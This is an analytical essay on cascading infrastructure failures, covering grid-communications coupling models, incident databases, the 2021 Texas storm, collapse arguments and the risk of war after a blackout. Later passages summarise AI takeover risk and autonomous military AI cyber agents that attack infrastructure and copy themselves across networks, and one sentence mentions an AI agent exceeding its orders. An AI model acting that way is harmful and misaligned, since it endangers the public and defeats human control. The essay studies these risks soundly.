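In Buldyrev's model, communications affect the grid only by harming it when they fail. In a real grid, they also let operators see an overloaded line and reduce supply or demand before the line fails. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested how much this matters.

They paired a 2,383-node model of Poland's grid with a communications network that had nearly the same layout. They varied the share of grid nodes linked to that network, removed 5% of nodes at random, and estimated the chance that the grid could still serve at least half of its load. They then compared the results with a version of Buldyrev's model.

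| Model | What happens when one network fails | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Buldyrev's model | A node's failure removes its partner at once | Harmful |
| Ideal smart grid | Batteries keep all communications running | Helpful |
| Non-ideal smart grid | A place that loses half its load has a 50% chance of losing communications | Helpful |
| Vulnerable smart grid | Generators and customers disconnect as soon as local communications fail | Harmful |

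In the two cases where coupling helped, the grid did best when every node had a communications link. Korkali and colleagues also tested the non-ideal version on four other network layouts, and coupling reduced the risk in all of them. They consider the vulnerable version unrealistic because engineers design grids to avoid that kind of dependence.

The disagreement is about what equipment does when it loses contact with its control center, and the few known cases support Korkali and colleagues. When attackers cut communications with about 30 Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025, the farms kept producing electricity. But the models by Korkali and colleagues also have limits, since they assume that the control center always chooses the best response and that failures are random. A real attacker might send false commands through the communications network instead of cutting it off, and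 more coupling would then give the attacker more to control.

Neither group models recovery, when the two networks may depend on each other most. In Spain, power stations kept running without central instructions until their own relays disconnected them, but failed voice links slowed the restart.

### Counting real cascades

If infrastructure sectors often made each other's failures worse, records of ordinary failures should show it. Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues looked for this feedback in a database of more than 2,375 serious incidents from news reports around the world, and found hardly any reports of it in the European cases (*Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe*, 2009). Their later paper, *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (2010), reached the same conclusion after the database had grown to over 4,500 events.

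In a third paper, *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011), the same five researchers reported that cascades between sectors were fairly common but that most stopped quickly. The cascades followed a small number of one-way paths around energy and telecommunications. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) adds that failures rarely reach infrastructure four or five steps down the chain.

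A cascade with few steps can still disrupt many services, because so many depend directly on power and telecommunications. Stergiopoulos and colleagues describe a case in Rome in 2004, when a broken pipe flooded a major telecommunications site. The water stopped the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. The failure spread directly to six other organizations or networks. The airport closed its check-in desks, banks and post offices had delays, and many people lost phone service. The city's power distributor also lost remote monitoring and control of its network, but the account mentions no resulting blackout.

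These records probably miss some feedback between systems, since a reporter covering a blackout may never learn that a failed phone link delayed the repair. They also end in 2009, before cloud services became so important. The larger problem is that, although they are good evidence that most cascades are short, they provide little evidence about very rare, severe ones. If none of 4,500 incidents grew into a global failure, the chance per incident is probably below 1 in 1,500. But there are hundreds of incidents a year, so a chance just below that limit would still mean a global failure every several years on average.

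### Texas in February 2021

The clearest case of two sectors disrupting each other came during a winter storm in Texas. Many power stations there burn natural gas, and many gas wells and processing plants run on electricity. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) describes how both the gas and power systems failed in the cold. Gas production in the state fell by 70% from its January average, and for over two days an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable, nearly half of the grid's record winter demand.

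Soon after midnight on February 15, generators were failing so fast that the grid's frequency began to drop. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, started cutting off customers at 1:20 a.m., but the frequency kept falling. Once it fell below a set level, operators had nine minutes before relays would disconnect another 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the whole grid. They raised it back above that level after a little over four minutes.

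The power cuts then made the gas shortage worse. The Texas Tribune reports that gas companies did not have to register their facilities as critical, so utilities cut power to some of the sites that supplied fuel to power stations. Van Eeten and colleagues had concluded that their findings weakened the case for more intrusive public oversight of infrastructure, but at least one narrow rule, requiring gas companies to register critical facilities, would probably have been worth having in Texas.

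Gas and power failures did worsen each other, but the effect was probably small. Gas supply problems caused about 27% of generator failures across Texas and neighboring states, and power losses caused about 22% of the fall in gas production, according to FERC (2021). Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate that each loss of generation led to a further loss 6% as large. This estimate is too high in one respect, because ice and wind had brought down some of the power lines to gas facilities before ERCOT cut anyone off. The cold caused most of the damage by hitting both systems at once, and 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel problems already had them before the cuts began.

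That average could badly understate what would have happened if the whole grid had gone down. Every gas facility that depended on it would have lost power just as operators needed gas to restart the power stations.

Other services also failed. Officials told more than 14 million people to boil their water. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumps. Texas has nearly three quarters of US basic chemical capacity, and as much as 80% of it was offline after the storm. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated losses of $80 billion to $130 billion, about 1% of the $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe.

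Texas's final count was 246 deaths. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that 161 of them were from hypothermia, 25 from worsened existing illnesses, for example when dialysis or oxygen stopped, and 19 from carbon monoxide. The count also includes 22 deaths on dangerous roads, which had little to do with electricity. The Texas Tribune (2022) cites a BuzzFeed estimate that the true toll was four or five times an earlier official figure of 151, or roughly 600 to 750. In a state of 29 million people, that is up to 26 deaths per million, more than twice the rate in New York's 2003 blackout. The same rate worldwide would mean about 200,000 deaths.

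The Texas grid's isolation helped other states but left Texas with little outside power. The grid has no AC lines to its neighbors and could import only a little over 1,000 MW, so its operator, ERCOT, had to cut off 20,000 MW of demand at the worst point. The grid operator for much of the central United States imported nearly 13,000 MW from the east, where the weather was milder. That operator and another to its west cut a combined 3,418 MW. A stronger link would have let Texas import more, but it might also have spread a collapse to other states.

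### The case for a global collapse

Thomas Homer-Dixon made an early version of the case in *The Rise of Complex Terrorism* (2002), an essay in *Foreign Policy*. He argued that rich societies had become easier to disrupt because their systems were closely connected and their wealth and expertise were concentrated in a few places. In his view, a small group could turn a society's own technology against it, and public fear would add to the damage. The essay opens with a fictional attack on California's grid in July 2003. The real blackout of August 2003 was an accident and happened much further east.

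In *Synchronous failure* (2015), Homer-Dixon and ten colleagues propose a broader theory in which stresses build up in several systems, such as energy, food and finance, until each changes abruptly. If the changes come close together, they can combine into one crisis and spread around the world. Their examples are the financial, energy and food crises of 2008 and 2009.

This year's events have partly tested whether several systems could fail together worldwide. The world has had its largest oil disruption ever, a fertilizer shortage and attacks on Ukraine's power grid, but its economy is still growing by about 3%. AI spending and unusually full oil stocks helped, so the same shocks might do more damage in another year.

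David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that fragility may be a normal result of technological progress. Companies that keep spare capacity lose business to cheaper rivals that don't, so the whole economy gradually loses its reserves. People also forget older methods they might need after a collapse. This plausibly explains why utilities hold few spare transformers, but governments can require reserves despite competition, as members of the International Energy Agency do with oil.

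Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. She contrasts a sudden takeover by a very capable AI system with a gradual build-up of smaller harms, such as weaker security, less trust and damaged institutions. Each harm might be tolerable alone, but together they could leave society so weak that a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. The Granada transformer and the losses on US subprime loans are smaller examples of a modest shock hitting a weakened system.

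Years without a collapse fit her theory as well as they fit the view that society is robust. One way to tell the two apart is to track margins such as spare parts, fuel stocks, bank capital and the number of people who can run equipment by hand. If those margins keep shrinking, a year without a collapse is weaker evidence that society is robust.

Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar describe a more direct route in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025). They argue that states will have strong reasons to build AI agents that attack infrastructure without human direction, and that such weapons could cause a catastrophe. They propose defenses including political agreements, defensive AI and non-digital backups. An agent that copied itself from network to network would not be a bounded attack, and its reach would depend on how many systems it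 could enter. But it would still have to cause physical effects in each one, and people could disconnect equipment once they noticed the attack.

### Objections from history

Sean Lawson argues in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013) that officials and commentators have long exaggerated what cyberattacks would do to society. Their scenarios usually assume that when infrastructure fails, people panic and social order breaks down. Lawson cites research on blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing, which generally finds that people help each other and improvise, and that technical systems recover sooner than planners expected. The ball-bearing raids on Germany support these findings, and so does Ukraine, which has kept functioning during four years of strikes on its grid.

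A defender of the global scenario can reply that help came from outside in nearly all of these cases. Ukraine, for example, imports electricity and equipment from countries that aren't being bombed. What Lawson presents is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a regional outage would cause social collapse, but it doesn't show how people would behave in the third month of an outage on several continents. Even if they still cooperated, they could run short of supplies such as insulin and diesel.

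Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020) considers collapses that kill half, 90% or 99.99% of people, and concludes that extinction would be very unlikely to follow in any of these cases. Survivors would be spread over many places, and with so few people left, the remaining food and tools would last long enough for them to relearn how to farm.

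Manheim's argument about lost skills is partly a reply to this kind of optimism, since a society that has forgotten its older methods would take longer to relearn them. In Rodriguez's worst cases, however, the survivors need only simple farming, and hundreds of millions of people still farm with few industrial inputs. Her conclusion about extinction looks sound, but it does little to lower the estimate of deaths, because billions of people could die in a collapse from which humanity eventually recovers. Surviving stocks would also run out much sooner if most people were still alive, as they would be early in a worldwide blackout.

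### Ten grids and one shared flaw

A blackout cannot spread through power lines from one synchronous area to another, so a worldwide blackout would need separate failures in many of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker tries to black out ten separate grids at the same time and has a 30% chance of succeeding with each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. If all ten grids have the same equipment, and a single flaw in it determines whether every attack succeeds, the chance that all ten fail is 30%.

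The table also includes an intermediate case, with a 10% chance that a shared flaw determines all the outcomes and a 90% chance that they are independent.

| Outcome | Independent | 10% chance of a decisive shared flaw | Certain shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of grids that fail | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None fail | 3% | 10% | 70% |
| At least five fail | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| All ten fail | 0.0006% | 3% | 30% |

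The average is the same in every column, but even a 10% chance of a decisive shared flaw makes total failure about 5,000 times more likely than if the systems failed independently.

Klaver and Luiijf's *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures* lists use of the same vulnerable software or equipment as a cause of simultaneous failures, alongside floods and wildfires. It defines common-cause failures as affecting systems in the same area, which fits a flood but not a software flaw. The CrowdStrike update, for example, hit computers around the world, and this year's attacks on water plants reached 12 US states.

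But getting into a network is only part of an attack. Suppose the 30% chance combines a 60% chance of getting into a grid's control systems and a 50% chance of causing a blackout from there. If one shared flaw gives the attacker access to either all ten grids or none, but causing a blackout still depends on each grid separately, all ten fail about 6 times in 10,000. That is a hundred times more likely than if both steps were independent across grids, but 500 times less likely than if one flaw determined both steps for all ten.

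The second step probably differs a lot between grids. They have different layouts, power sources and safety settings, and they are not all under strain at the same time. Demand in one country may peak on a summer afternoon while it is night in another. AI agents could provide the labor to attack ten grids at once, but an attacker who waited for the worst day on one grid would have to hit most of the others on an ordinary day. Attacking them one after another would allow better timing, but would warn the operators who had not yet been hit.

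A worldwide blackout would also have to last a little over eight weeks to kill 10 million people, even if it doubled the death rate, as in the high estimate for Iraq. Doubling the rate would mean about 1.2 million extra deaths a week, since that is how many people die worldwide in a normal week. If the equipment was intact, most grids could probably restart well before eight weeks, although each would have to do so without help from neighboring grids. The dangerous case is a shared flaw that lets an attacker ruin the same slow-to-replace part in many countries. Nobody has publicly shown whether such a flaw exists.

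### An outage that starts a war

A much smaller attack could cause a global catastrophe if a government responded to it with war. The death toll would then depend on states' weapons and decisions, and very little on how far the blackout spread. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, mostly through famine, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. Other scientists dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, but even a far smaller famine would kill more people than the highest blackout estimate.

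In its 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the US government said it might consider using nuclear weapons after a significant non-nuclear attack on the country's civilian population or infrastructure. But states have responded to cyberattacks with restraint. Neither the blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 nor NotPetya led other countries to retaliate militarily. Public opinion may contribute to this restraint. In survey experiments that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019 as *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a physical attack with the same effects.

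That restraint is less reassuring about a large attack, because no known cyberattack has killed thousands of people. Mistaken blame is a particular danger. In November 2026, outages recurred for about a week before US officials said publicly that they had found no sign of a foreign attack. During a military crisis, leaders might feel they had only hours to respond and might read a blackout as the first stage of an invasion. A small group could exploit this by making its attack look like a rival state's work. An AI agent that exceeded its orders could cause the same confusion without anyone intending it.

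Even a very small chance of war can add more expected deaths than the outage causes. A week-long blackout affecting 100 million people might cause up to about 17,000 excess deaths. If it also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war that killed 100 million, the war would add 100,000 expected deaths, about six times as many. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the real probability. It would depend mainly on relations between the countries involved and on how quickly investigators could establish who was responsible. Spare transformers and backup fuel would lower it only slightly, by giving leaders more time before they had to act.
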